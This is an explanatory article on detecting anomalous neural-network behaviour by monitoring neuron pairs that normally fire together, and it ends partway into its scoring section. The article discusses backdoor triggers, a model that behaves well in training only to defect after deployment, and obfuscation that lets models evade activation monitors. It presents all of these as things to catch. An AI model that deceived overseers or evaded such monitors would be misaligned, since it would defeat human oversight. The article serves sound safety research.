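# Detecting unusual model behaviour from neurons that normally fire together

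## What the method is and where it comes from

A co-activation check monitors a neural network while people use it. Some pairs of neurons in a trained network almost always switch on together. An engineer records those pairs on inputs believed to be harmless, and the check then flags any input on which one neuron in a pair switches on without the other. The method is part of mechanistic anomaly detection, a line of AI safety research on catching outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, even when the outputs themselves look fine. The pair check is about the simplest detector of this kind, which makes it easier to see the assumptions behind the whole approach.

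### Neurons, firing and the trusted set

A neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, which goes on to the next layer. Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, describe one of the most common of these functions, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero has no effect on later layers.

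A neuron fires when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. For ReLU, the obvious threshold is zero. Some other activation functions give small non-zero values nearly always, so researchers have to choose a threshold. In both cases, the check ignores how strongly a neuron fires, so activations of 0.2 and 40 both count as firing. A co-activation is two or more neurons firing on the same input. Language models process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute new activations for each one, so for these models it usually makes more sense to check whether two neurons fire at the same token position.

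Training tends to produce groups of neurons that are jointly responsible for particular outcomes. Myllyaho and colleagues cite work by Tian and colleagues on a driving network, in which one group of neurons tended to fire when the network's output was to turn left and another when it was to turn right. In a network that classifies photographs, we would likewise expect dogs and cats to activate at least partly different groups.

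To know which pairs are normal, the engineer needs a trusted set, which is a collection of inputs believed to be free of bad behaviour. People judge which inputs to trust, perhaps because someone wrote them by hand or investigated each case more thoroughly than would be practical every day. The set contains no examples of the bad behaviour and doesn't need any. With enough labelled examples of misbehaviour, an engineer could train an ordinary classifier to recognise it, which would be an easier problem. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the alignment researcher Mark Xu, framed the harder problem as whether anyone can detect bad behaviour without a precise description of it in advance.

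With those terms in place the method takes three steps.

1. Run the network on the trusted set and record, for each pair of neurons, how often they fire together and how often one fires alone.
2. Run it on a new input and note which neurons fire.
3. Flag the input if the new pattern contradicts the record.

In an invented example, neurons A and B each fire on 2,000 of 10,000 trusted photographs, and they fire together on 1,990, so each fires without the other on only ten. If A fires on the next photograph and B does not, that photograph shows a pattern found in only one in a thousand trusted photographs. This is weak evidence by itself, because a network of 5,000 neurons contains about 12.5 million pairs, and on any photograph one neuron in some of these pairs will fire without the other. A usable detector therefore has to combine many pairs into one number.

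### The normal reason for an output

Paul Christiano formulated the wider problem in general terms in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that works on the theory of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model represents internally but does not report.

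In Christiano's running example, cameras point at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. In every training case where the diamond appears on camera, it appears because it is really there, which is the normal reason for the picture. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, and a good model predicts this. But the picture is now stable because the robber took care to find a fake that looks right, not because light keeps bouncing off one stable object from frame to frame.

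The formal problem starts with a function f, which runs the model on an input and reduces the output to one number, such as how strongly the model predicts a visible diamond. On a dataset D (the trusted set), f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of the gap f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that account for the variation of f on D, and how much comes from something new. Suppose f averages 0.60 on D and reaches 0.95 on x*. If the familiar mechanisms account for 0.05 of that gap and leave 0.30 unexplained, x* is a mechanistic anomaly, regardless of how it looks to a person.

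This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for strange inputs. A photograph of a dog in a diving suit is a strange input. A classifier may still recognise the dog by its muzzle and ears, using the same neurons as always, and in that case there is nothing anomalous about how it reached the answer. For the reverse case, consider one of the tests that Christiano proposed for language models, in which a character in a story screams. Suppose that in all the stories in D the model produces the scream because it represents the character as frightened, and that in a new story it represents the character as excited. The story is ordinary and so is the scream, yet the model has arrived at it by another route. (The new route is also harmless, and a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm for practical purposes.)

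All of this depends on what "reason" means, and in 2022 ARC had no definition it considered adequate. It hoped to get one from heuristic arguments, which are explanations that assume quantities are independent except for the correlations they specify. A co-activation check avoids the need for a definition by recording that A and B fire together on trusted inputs, without explaining why. A departure from this record counts as a sign that the reason has changed. Replacing an explanation with a record is a large change, and most doubts about the method stem from it.

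Christiano had three uses in mind. In the vault case, a detector would identify whether a model predicts that the cameras will show a diamond because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the cameras. It would also recognise inputs containing the trigger that activates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. Finally, if a model behaved well in training only as a means to some other end, the detector might catch it when it stopped behaving well after deployment.

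In the backdoor case, the detector has an advantage because it is given the input that triggers the backdoor. Christiano expected that searching a model for a backdoor without such an input would be much harder. The deployment case is the most speculative. If the detector flagged an input, the operators could shut the system down and retrain it on that input, though Christiano conceded that when the stakes are high enough, even a temporary shutdown could be a catastrophe.

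Later researchers have kept the definition but use different tools. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) applies it to the supervision of language models, which may respond to factors their supervisors haven't noticed. The paper's detectors use internal features to flag suspect training signals, which people can then investigate or discard. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) notes that a correct label can confirm an output without showing whether a normal mechanism produced it. The paper therefore measures how far samples from the trusted set can account for the output, and treats the output as anomalous if they can't. It also warns that detectors that work on a model's internal activations are vulnerable to obfuscation, meaning that a model can be made to hide the difference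 between normal and anomalous cases. A co-activation check is a detector of this type. ARC itself has become a little less enthusiastic, and a later overview of its research plan lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

### Why nobody has to know what a neuron means

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what the parts of a network compute in terms a person can follow. It could in principle solve the vault problem directly. Suppose the predictor first estimates the state of the vault (diamond safe, diamond gone with a picture propped in front of the camera, or diamond gone and the shelf visibly bare) and then produces the image from that estimate. An analyst who understood both stages could see which state the model had estimated.

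A less ambitious analyst studies the network only on untampered inputs, mapping the parts that matter there and leaving out those that never seem to do anything. On a tampered input, the mapped parts no longer account for the output, because an unmapped part is now producing it. The analyst can detect this without knowing what the unmapped part does.

The next step is to erase the labels on the mapped parts as well. The alarm still works, because it depends only on whether the familiar parts account for the output, not on what they represent. Detection therefore doesn't require people to understand the parts, which is the slow and expensive part of interpretability. The pair check simplifies this further. It relies only on B normally firing with A, whether A responds to ears, to fur or to nothing that has a name.

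Developers can train a hidden failure out of a model by provoking it, but they have to recognise the failure when it appears. They can also edit out the part of the model responsible, if they know which part that is. Anomaly detection works without either piece of information, but it only flags individual outputs and does not change the model. The flag also gives investigators little to start from. They might learn only that neurons 812 and 4,067 did not fire together as they normally do.

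### The alternative of a trusted copy

Distillation, which means training a second, usually smaller model to imitate the first, may be a simpler alternative. Suppose the copy, m, has learned from the original, M, on trusted inputs only, so that people are willing to rely on it. (If the copy also learns from inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, it may pick up the backdoor.) The operators could then retire M and always return m(x). Or they could keep both models as a kind of anomaly detector, which returns M(x) when the difference d between M(x) and m(x) is below some threshold and returns nothing when it is above.

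Checking the original model's output, M(x), against a trusted copy's output, m(x), takes more compute than using the copy alone, because every input has to go through both models. It also sometimes leaves the user with no answer. The benefit is that M(x) may be better than m(x), but this doesn't seem to justify the drawbacks. A strict threshold allows M(x) only when it is nearly the same as m(x), so the user gains almost nothing. A looser threshold allows more of the original's better answers, but also more of the outputs it was meant to block. Anyone with a trusted copy good enough to compare against therefore has a decent case for simply using the copy.

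This argument depends on having a copy of the original model. Checking whether two neurons that normally fire together still do so is the simplest example of a detector that doesn't need a copy, since it uses only the original model's activations. A good copy may also be hard to get. The original might be valuable because it handles inputs far outside the trusted set, and on those inputs the copy's output, m(x), may be confidently wrong without any warning.

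A second reply is that comparing M(x) with m(x) tests only outputs. If both models predict a diamond on camera, d is close to zero, even if M predicts it because of the robber's fake. A detector that examines how M reached its answer could flag this. It could also accept an answer very different from the copy's, as long as M reached it in the usual way, so it would reject fewer good answers. That reduction is much of the reason for wanting a mechanistic detector, and whether something as crude as a pair check can achieve any of it is an empirical question.

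### Broken pairs and rare co-activations

A firing pattern can be unusual in two ways. In a broken pair, only one of two neurons that normally fire together fires. In a rare co-activation, two neurons that normally do not fire together both fire. A detector that counts one kind can miss the other.

A toy network shows how far they can diverge. Of its four neurons, only A and B fire on each trusted photograph of a dog, and only C and D fire on each trusted photograph of a cat.

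| Neurons that fire on the new input | Broken pairs | Rare co-activations |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 (A–B) | 0 |
| A, B, C and D | 0 | 4 (A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D) |
| A and C | 2 (A–B, C–D) | 1 (A–C) |
| none | 0 | 0 |

If only half of the dog group fires, the input produces a broken pair but no rare co-activations. If the dog and cat groups both fire in full, as they might well for a photograph of a dog and a cat together, every neuron has its usual partner, and only the count of rare co-activations shows that the input is unusual.

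Interest in rare co-activations developed largely separately from ARC's work, in software engineering. Testers of ordinary programs look for lines of code that no test has executed, and testers of neural networks adapted this idea by looking for neurons that no test input had activated. Myllyaho and colleagues also wanted to monitor activations in a running system, and knew of only one earlier attempt. Cheng and colleagues had recorded a typical activation pattern for each class of input, using selected neurons in the second-to-last layer, and flagged predictions that strayed too far from it. Myllyaho and colleagues extended the record to every pair of neurons in the network. They reasoned that neurons that often fire together belong to a group, so when neurons from separate groups fire at once, the network is probably doing something unusual. They counted only these rare co-activations,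 so their results can't be assumed to apply to broken pairs.

Both counts miss the case in the bottom row of the table, where all four neurons are silent. No trusted photograph produced this pattern, but an input that does breaks no pair and creates no new one. To detect it, a monitor would also have to record how often each individual neuron fires.

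## Recording which neurons normally fire together

Before a monitor can flag two neurons that have stopped firing together, an engineer has to find out which neurons normally do. Counting how often neurons fire together is simple, but deciding what to count is difficult, because the same two neurons can look closely linked or unrelated depending on the layer, threshold or statistic chosen.

### Layers and token positions

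An engineer could monitor the whole network, as Myllyaho and colleagues did. Their image classifiers were mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture so that each filter produces a grid of activations. A pooling layer then keeps only the strongest activation in each small square of the grid. Myllyaho and colleagues recorded the values after pooling, since only those affect the next layer. Judging by the layer sizes they give, even a network for greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels has about 11,000 units and about 60 million pairs.

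Recording only pairs within one layer, or in neighbouring layers, greatly reduces the number of pairs. Neurons in the same layer receive the same inputs, so those that fire together tend to be responding to the same thing. In neighbouring layers, the earlier neuron may help activate the later one. If one fires without the other, the earlier neuron's signal may not have reached the later one, or something else may have activated the later one.

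For a language model, the usual rule counts two neurons as firing together only if both fire at the same token. A looser rule counts them if they fire anywhere in the same stretch of text. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used blocks of 256 tokens to find units that fire in the same document. The choice matters because, in a file of computer code, a unit that responds to indentation and one that responds to function names might both fire in nearly every block but almost never at the same token.

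Counting which neurons fire together at the same token misses some connections between neurons, because language models move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letter of a given word. Past layer 17, attention had moved the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. A record that pairs early and late neurons at the word's position would miss that connection.

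Tokens that carry no text need separate treatment. Many models receive a special marker at the start of every input, and it can activate many units at once. In 2024 Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that this marker accounted for much of the strong co-occurrence they measured in Gemma 2 2B, so they excluded special tokens from the count. If an engineer includes them, the record will contain many pairs that seem to fire together reliably because both fire at one position in each text.

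### When a neuron counts as firing

A threshold of zero suits ReLU neurons because it separates those that affect the next layer from those that don't. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) notes that ReLU sets a substantial portion of a network's activations to zero, so both groups are usually large.

Even with ReLU, an activation of 0.001 counts as firing although it has almost no effect. Myllyaho and colleagues therefore repeated their counts with two higher thresholds, chosen to discard the weakest 1% and the weakest 10% of non-zero activations. In one network, these thresholds were 0.0156 and 0.112. With 5% as the cut-off for "rare", raising the threshold from zero to 0.112 increased the average number of rare co-activations on correctly classified pictures from about 39,000 to about 45,000, a noticeable but modest change.

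Smoother activation functions have no such clean boundary. GELU, for example, multiplies the incoming sum x by Φ(x), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A neuron with a sum of 0.05 has an activation of about 0.03, and one with a sum of −0.75 has an activation of about −0.17. With a threshold of zero, the first counts as firing and the second does not, although the second's activation is more than six times as large in magnitude.

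Most current language models use a gated design, which makes a zero threshold even less reliable for deciding whether a neuron is firing. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making language models run faster, the most widely adopted version is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. Each neuron computes two weighted sums, u and g, and its activation is u × SiLU(g), where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)). If g is 3 and u is −2, the activation is about −5.7. This neuron strongly affects the next layer, but a zero threshold classes it as silent.

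A threshold on the activation's absolute value would catch a large negative activation such as −5.7, but it would also treat −5.7 and +5.7 as the same event, although they push the next layer in opposite directions. Recording positive and negative firing separately avoids this but doubles the number of units. A threshold can still separate firing from non-firing if many activations are at or near zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) describes a significant fraction of zero or near-zero values as a general tendency of deep learning models, and investigates it in modern gated models.

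Measured distributions show why a single firing threshold for all neurons is risky. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted how often neurons in the attention layers of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, take each value. These neurons output a weighted sum with no activation function after it, and most had a roughly bell-shaped or double-exponential distribution, symmetric about zero. A neuron like this exceeds zero on about half of all tokens, and two unrelated ones do so together on about a quarter, so counting every value above zero as firing gives little information.

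A minority looked quite different, including one neuron with two peaks, neither at zero. Two peaks suggest two states, which suits an on/off record. But if both peaks are above zero, a threshold of zero records both states as "on", and the neuron appears to fire all the time.

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that each neuron has a resting value, usually zero, and departs from it when it detects something relevant. When they replaced the activations of half the attention neurons in Mistral 7B with constants, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with each neuron's most common value, 49.7% with its average and 48.0% with zero. The advantage of the most common value was small, and it disappeared in a vision model, but it gives some reason to measure firing as distance from a neuron's own resting value. The researchers chose attention neurons because the activation functions of ordinary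 neurons favour positive values, which makes those neurons harder to analyse. Most co-activation checks would use ordinary neurons, so the distributions found in attention neurons cannot be assumed to apply.

Another option is to set each neuron's threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of its activations on the trusted set. Every neuron then fires on 5% of trusted inputs, which makes pairs easy to compare. But this rule counts neurons that are never strongly active as firing as often as the rest.

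Near misses occur at any threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and B usually reaches 0.6 when A fires, a harmless dip to 0.49 counts as a break. The engineer could instead count a break only when the gap is wide, for instance when A is above 1 and B is below 0.1. This gives fewer breaks, but the remaining ones are less likely to come from small changes in activation near the threshold.

### Measures of co-activation

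The threshold turns each trusted input into a row with one entry per neuron, which is 1 if the neuron fires and 0 if it doesn't. If X is the matrix of all these rows, the product XᵀX contains every count the engineer needs. Its entry for neurons A and B is the number of inputs on which both fire, and its diagonal entry for A is the number on which A fires. Myllyaho and colleagues computed the same counts with nested loops, and the work grows with the number of inputs times the square of the number of neurons.

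Suppose that of 10,000 trusted inputs, A fires on 1,000, B fires on 1,000, and both fire on 990. Subtraction gives the rest.

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| A silent | 10 | 8,990 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Five measures summarise such a table:

- Joint frequency is the share of inputs on which both fire: P(A and B) = 990/10,000 = 0.099.
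- Conditional frequency is the share of A's firings that B joins: P(B given A) = 990/1,000 = 0.99.
- Lift compares joint firing with what independence would produce: P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = 0.099/0.01 = 9.9.
- The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ones and zeros. Multiply the two counts on which the neurons agree, subtract the product of the two on which they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals. This gives (990 × 8,990 − 10 × 10)/9,000,000, or about 0.99.
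- Covariance is the difference where lift is the ratio: P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = 0.099 − 0.01 = 0.089.

All five look healthy for this pair. They come apart on others, again with 10,000 inputs.

| Pair | A fires | B fires | Both fire | Joint | P(B given A) | Lift | Phi | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair above | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.089 |
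| B nearly always on | 1,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both common | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.245 |
| A never without B | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| One coincidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

The first two rows have the same joint frequency and the same conditional frequency, although the neurons in the second row are independent and fire together often only because B fires on almost every input. Lift distinguishes the two rows, but its maximum depends on how rarely the neurons fire. Two neurons that each fire on half of the inputs cannot exceed a lift of 2, while a single coincidence between two rare neurons gives a lift of 10,000.

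Phi puts common and rare pairs on one scale, but it is symmetric. In the fourth row, A has never fired without B, so A firing alone would be surprising, but phi is only 0.30 because B often fires without A. Phi also doesn't account for the amount of data, so the single coincidence gets a perfect score.

Covariance favours common pairs, and for ones and zeros it is tiny whenever both neurons are rare. Its advantage is that it also works on raw activations, where it requires no threshold and keeps the information about strength. In that form it depends on scale, so neurons with large activations dominate, and it registers only straight-line relationships. (Mahalanobis distance, which the next section covers, uses the covariances of all neurons at once.)

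Conditional frequency seems the natural starting point for detecting broken pairs, because it distinguishes A firing without B from B firing without A. The engineer needs P(B given A) to judge the first case and P(A given B) to judge the second. Lift or phi can then filter out partners that always fire.

Myllyaho and colleagues used conditional frequency to define rare co-activations, calling one rare if P(B given A) had been below 5%, 1% or 0.1% on the training pictures. This definition can count two neurons firing together as rare even when one never fires without the other. Suppose A fires on 5,000 of 10,000 pictures and B fires on 40, all of them pictures on which A also fires. P(B given A) is then 0.8%, below the 1% cut-off, but the lift is 2, meaning that A and B fire together twice as often as they would if they were independent. Some of the co-activations counted as rare may therefore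 only reflect that one neuron fires often and the other seldom. Lift well below 1 would be a better sign that two neurons normally don't fire together.

Li and colleagues compared phi with four other measures. One was the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of inputs on which both units fire by the number on which at least one does. For A and B in the worked example, that is 990/1,010, or 0.98. Another was the simple matching coefficient, the share of inputs on which both units fire or neither does. It is a poor choice for units that rarely fire, because it counts inputs on which neither fires as agreement. A and B score 0.998, but so would two neurons that each fire on ten inputs and never together.

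In that comparison, groups built from phi most closely matched the groups that the units form by geometry, meaning by the directions they represent inside the model. This supports using phi to find related units, but it does not establish that something is wrong when two units with a high phi fail to fire together.

### How many pairs and how much data

A layer of n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8,386,560. Storing a four-byte count for each pair takes only about 34 megabytes. Recording pairs across 32 such layers as well as within them raises the number of pairs to about 8.6 billion and the storage to 34 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but feasible.

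Data is the tighter constraint. If a pair's true break rate is p, the chance that it never breaks in N independent inputs is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/N, so after N inputs without a break, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/N. After 10,000 such inputs, the pair could still break on three in every 10,000. For a conditional rate, only inputs on which A fires count towards N. After 1,000 of those without a break, B could still fail to fire on three in every 1,000 inputs on which A fires.

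Even a rate this small produces many breaks across a large number of pairs. If an engineer tracks 100,000 pairs with clean records and each in fact breaks on three inputs in 10,000, an ordinary harmless input breaks 30 of them on average. The bound also applies to only one pair at a time. To be 95% confident about all 8.4 million pairs simultaneously, the engineer can apply a standard correction, which replaces 3/N with about 19/N.

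Tokens from the same document are not independent, because they share a topic, a language and an author. A million tokens may come from only 1,000 documents. If a pair holds throughout a 5,000-token article on cricket, that is closer to one independent test than to 5,000. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents therefore brings N closer to the number of independent tests than using every token from a few documents.

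### Choosing pairs worth tracking

Most pairs are useless to a monitor because the neurons are unrelated or one of them hardly ever fires. The simplest filter sets a minimum number of firings, for instance 100 for each neuron, and a minimum conditional frequency. A slightly better method ranks pairs by the upper bound on their break rate, lowest first. That bound is 95% for a pair whose neurons fired together once and never apart, and about 0.3% for a pair with 1,000 joint firings and no breaks. The pair with one joint firing therefore falls to the bottom of the list, even though its phi is high.

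Recorded pairs can also duplicate each other. A group of 50 neurons that all fire together contains 1,225 pairs, and if one neuron falls silent, 49 of those pairs break at once. A monitor that counts this single event as 49 pieces of evidence will overstate the change. Keeping only the ten best partners of each neuron reduces the duplication and leaves at most 40,960 pairs in a layer of 4,096 neurons.

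Whatever the filter, choosing pairs and judging them on the same data makes them look more reliable than they are. If a million pairs each break on one input in 1,000, about 368,000 of them will get through 1,000 trusted inputs without a break by chance. The engineer keeps these pairs and records a break rate of zero, but they are no more reliable than the discarded ones, and about 368 of them will break on the next harmless input.

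The remedy is to choose pairs on one part of the trusted set and measure their break rates on another. This works only if the engineer does not then remove the pairs that broke in the second part, because that would use the second part for selection too. Setting an alarm threshold, which belongs to the scoring step, requires a third part.

Myllyaho and colleagues recorded their frequencies on the pictures they had used to train the networks, reasoning that these pictures represent what a network should be able to handle. But a network often fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so its firing patterns may also be more regular on them. The record could then understate how often the same patterns fail on new, harmless pictures. Trusted inputs that were not used in training avoid this problem.

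### Why neurons may be the wrong unit

So far the unit has been the individual neuron, mainly because neurons are readily available to record. But a language model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Suppose A fires on text about dogs and on text about tax, while B fires only on text about dogs. If 900 of A's firings in the trusted set concern dogs and 100 concern tax, P(B given A) is 0.90, so the pair looks only moderately reliable even though B always fires when A fires on dogs. If the trusted set contains no text about tax, P(B given A) is 1.00, and the first harmless question about tax breaks the pattern because A fires without B.

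A more basic problem is that the correlations between units depend on which axes we choose as the units. The activations of a layer form a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and rotating the axes changes the point's coordinates. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. These have variances of 1.9 and 0.1 and a correlation of zero, although they contain exactly the same information as a and b.

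This matters less for neurons with an activation function such as ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so gives the original axes a special status. It matters more for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its results. An engineer can rotate that space and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, without changing any output, so which pairs exist there depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

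Sparse autoencoders offer a different set of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero, and then to reconstruct x from f. The entries of f are its features. With W and b for learned weights and constants, the two steps are:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty that grows with the number or size of the non-zero entries in f. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few features. Li and colleagues note that these features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons and to fire in more consistent contexts.

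Autoencoder features suit a co-activation check because most are off at any given token. Zero is again a sensible boundary, although researchers often raise it to cut noise. Li and colleagues counted a feature as firing above 1, and Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. This approach requires training and running an extra network, and there are many more pairs to check, since 16,384 features make about 134 million. The autoencoder also never reconstructs x perfectly, and if unusual behaviour shows up only in the part it misses, no pair of features can reveal it.

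### What researchers have measured among features

Clarke and colleagues asked whether features fire independently of one another. They ran about two million tokens through GPT-2 Small with autoencoders of seven sizes, from 768 to 49,152 features, and compared how often each pair fired on the same token with how often it would if the features were independent. Most features were close to independent, but the observed counts varied more widely than predicted, with many pairs firing together less often than chance and a small fraction more often. In larger autoencoders, the groups of strongly linked features were smaller and rarer.

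A monitor that watches features has fewer strong pairs to track than the number of features suggests, and larger autoencoders provide even fewer. But it can use pairs that fire together less often than chance would predict to detect rare co-activations.

A pair can easily break for a trivial reason. One of the linked groups contained a feature for each day of the week and a "hub" feature that fired alongside them when the token had no space before it. "Monday" at the start of a line might therefore activate both the Monday feature and the hub, while " Monday" in the middle of a sentence might activate only the Monday feature. If the trusted set consisted mostly of calendars, with the day at the start of each line, ordinary prose would frequently break the pair.

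Groups can also reflect uncertainty about what the text means. Several features for different uses of "how" fired together when the text left it unclear which use was meant. If these features don't fire together on new text, that may only mean the new text is clearer.

Co-firing over longer stretches of text reflects topic. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and sorted 16,000 features from a middle layer into groups that fire in the same 256-token blocks. One group fired mainly on code and mathematics and another on ordinary English. They found this division with every measure of co-occurrence they tried. At this scale, a feature firing without its usual partner would be a fairly coarse signal, such as a code feature firing in a document with no other sign of code.

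In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used interventions to test whether features that fire together also work together or only respond to the same inputs. For each prompt, they took the five most active features at every token and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text because they were too unspecific. The links formed connected groups, some of which represented a country, a word, or a relation such as "capital city of".

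A correlation over one short prompt is weak evidence by itself, because two features that each fire once, on the same token, correlate perfectly. The interventions are more convincing. When Deng and colleagues switched off the group for China and amplified the group for Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". Such concept swaps succeeded on average in 96% of cases for facts about countries and 75% for translation, but only 48% for changes to verbs, including 6% for the verb "possess".

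They also found that prompts about China's capital and China's currency produced the same top groups for China. A monitor needs this stability because it compares each new input with a record made from other inputs. All of this evidence comes from short factual and linguistic prompts, though, and the groups might be less consistent in longer texts.

Stability also seems to vary with the type of word. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) found more spurious co-activations for open classes such as nouns and verbs, where one word form can play several roles, than for closed classes such as prepositions. Features associated with adverbs also fired with those for nouns, verbs and adjectives, perhaps because some adverb features respond to position or context rather than to adverbs themselves. Using one cut-off for all pairs would probably produce a record dominated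 by grammatical function words.

### How an autoencoder can create or destroy a pair

Some of the patterns among features come from training the autoencoder rather than from the model itself. The best-known case is feature splitting, where a small autoencoder might have one feature for mathematics and a larger one might have separate features for algebra and geometry.

Suppose a feature for typeset formulas fires on 1,000 inputs, and the mathematics feature fires on 990 of them. If the mathematics feature splits evenly into algebra and geometry, each fires on 495 of those inputs. P(mathematics given formulas) was 0.99, but P(algebra given formulas) is about 0.50, so a strong pair has disappeared. Splitting can also turn one strong pair into two. If mathematics almost never fired without formulas, algebra and geometry almost never do either, so P(formulas given algebra) and P(formulas given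 geometry) are both high.

Splitting can also create features that never fire together. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A record would list these two as features that don't normally fire together. An autoencoder with a single feature for the letter would have no such pair.

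Larger autoencoders may also merge concepts that a smaller one keeps separate. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an autoencoder with five features: circle, square, red, blue and green. A red circle makes two of them fire. With room for six features, the autoencoder can learn combinations such as "red circle" and "blue square", so that only one has to fire, which lowers the penalty. A monitor could notice a colour without a shape in the smaller autoencoder, but not in the larger one, where each feature combines the two. *Tree SAE* (2026) treats such merging as a failure to learn independent features, and adds that making an autoencoder bigger worsens splitting.

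Feature absorption is more damaging because it can make a monitor record two concepts as mutually exclusive when they actually occur together. Chanin and colleagues built a toy example with four known concepts. The first was present in 25% of inputs, and the second in 5%, always alongside the first. An ideal record would give this pair a phi of about 0.40. But the trained autoencoder reduced the number of active features by folding the first concept into the feature for the second. The first feature then fired only when the second concept was absent, so the two features never fired together and phi fell to about −0.11.

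The same thing happens in real models. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short", because a feature specific to that word encoded its first letter instead. Chanin and colleagues tested several hundred language-model autoencoders and found absorption in all of them, with more in the wider and sparser ones. Each absorbed word adds an exception to the record of which features fire together. If "short" were missing from the trusted set, its first appearance would look like a broken pair.

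Smaller autoencoders do not solve the problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with fewer features than there are underlying concepts mixes correlated concepts together, and that the mixing gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from theory, that its training method cannot recover concepts separately once they co-occur above a critical level. This particularly affects pair checks, which depend most on distinguishing concepts that nearly always occur together, because these are also the hardest for autoencoders to separate.

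Newer training methods may help. *C²R* (2026) adds a constraint that reduced both absorption and overlap between features in Gemma 2 2B, and the result held across five training runs with different random starting points. Less absorption should mean fewer misleading pairs, but measuring absorption only indirectly tests whether the features would work well in a monitor.

Even a good autoencoder gives only one of several possible sets of features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compared autoencoders that differed in their random starting point. In one example, a feature from each responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". A matching procedure assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. The second feature evidently covered much that the first did not, so the features that fire with it would differ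 too. An engineer who replaces the autoencoder therefore has to record the pairs again. To find out whether a pair comes from the model or from the autoencoder, the engineer can train several autoencoders and check whether a similar pair appears in each.

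## Turning the normal pattern into a score for one input

Computing a correlation takes many inputs. A new input gives only one activation for A and one for B, so it has no correlation to compare with the recorded one. A batch of new inputs would have correlations, but a monitor usually has to check inputs one at a time. It therefore needs an anomaly score, a number that rises as one input's activations depart from the normal pattern. Most of the methods below measure how badly the new activations fit the recorded relationships. One instead computes new correlations across the many positions inside a single image or text.

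### Counting unusual pairs

The simplest score counts broken pairs. The engineer first lists the ordered pairs A → B for which P(B given A) on the trusted set was at least, say, 0.99. For each new input, the monitor then does the following:

1. Mark each neuron 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not.
2. Go through the list and count the pairs in which A is 1 and B is 0.
3. Divide by the number of listed pairs in which A is 1.

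If xᵢ is the mark of neuron i, and Rᵢⱼ is 1 when the pair i → j is on the list and 0 otherwise, the score is:

broken-pair score = Σ Rᵢⱼ xᵢ(1 − xⱼ) / Σ Rᵢⱼ xᵢ

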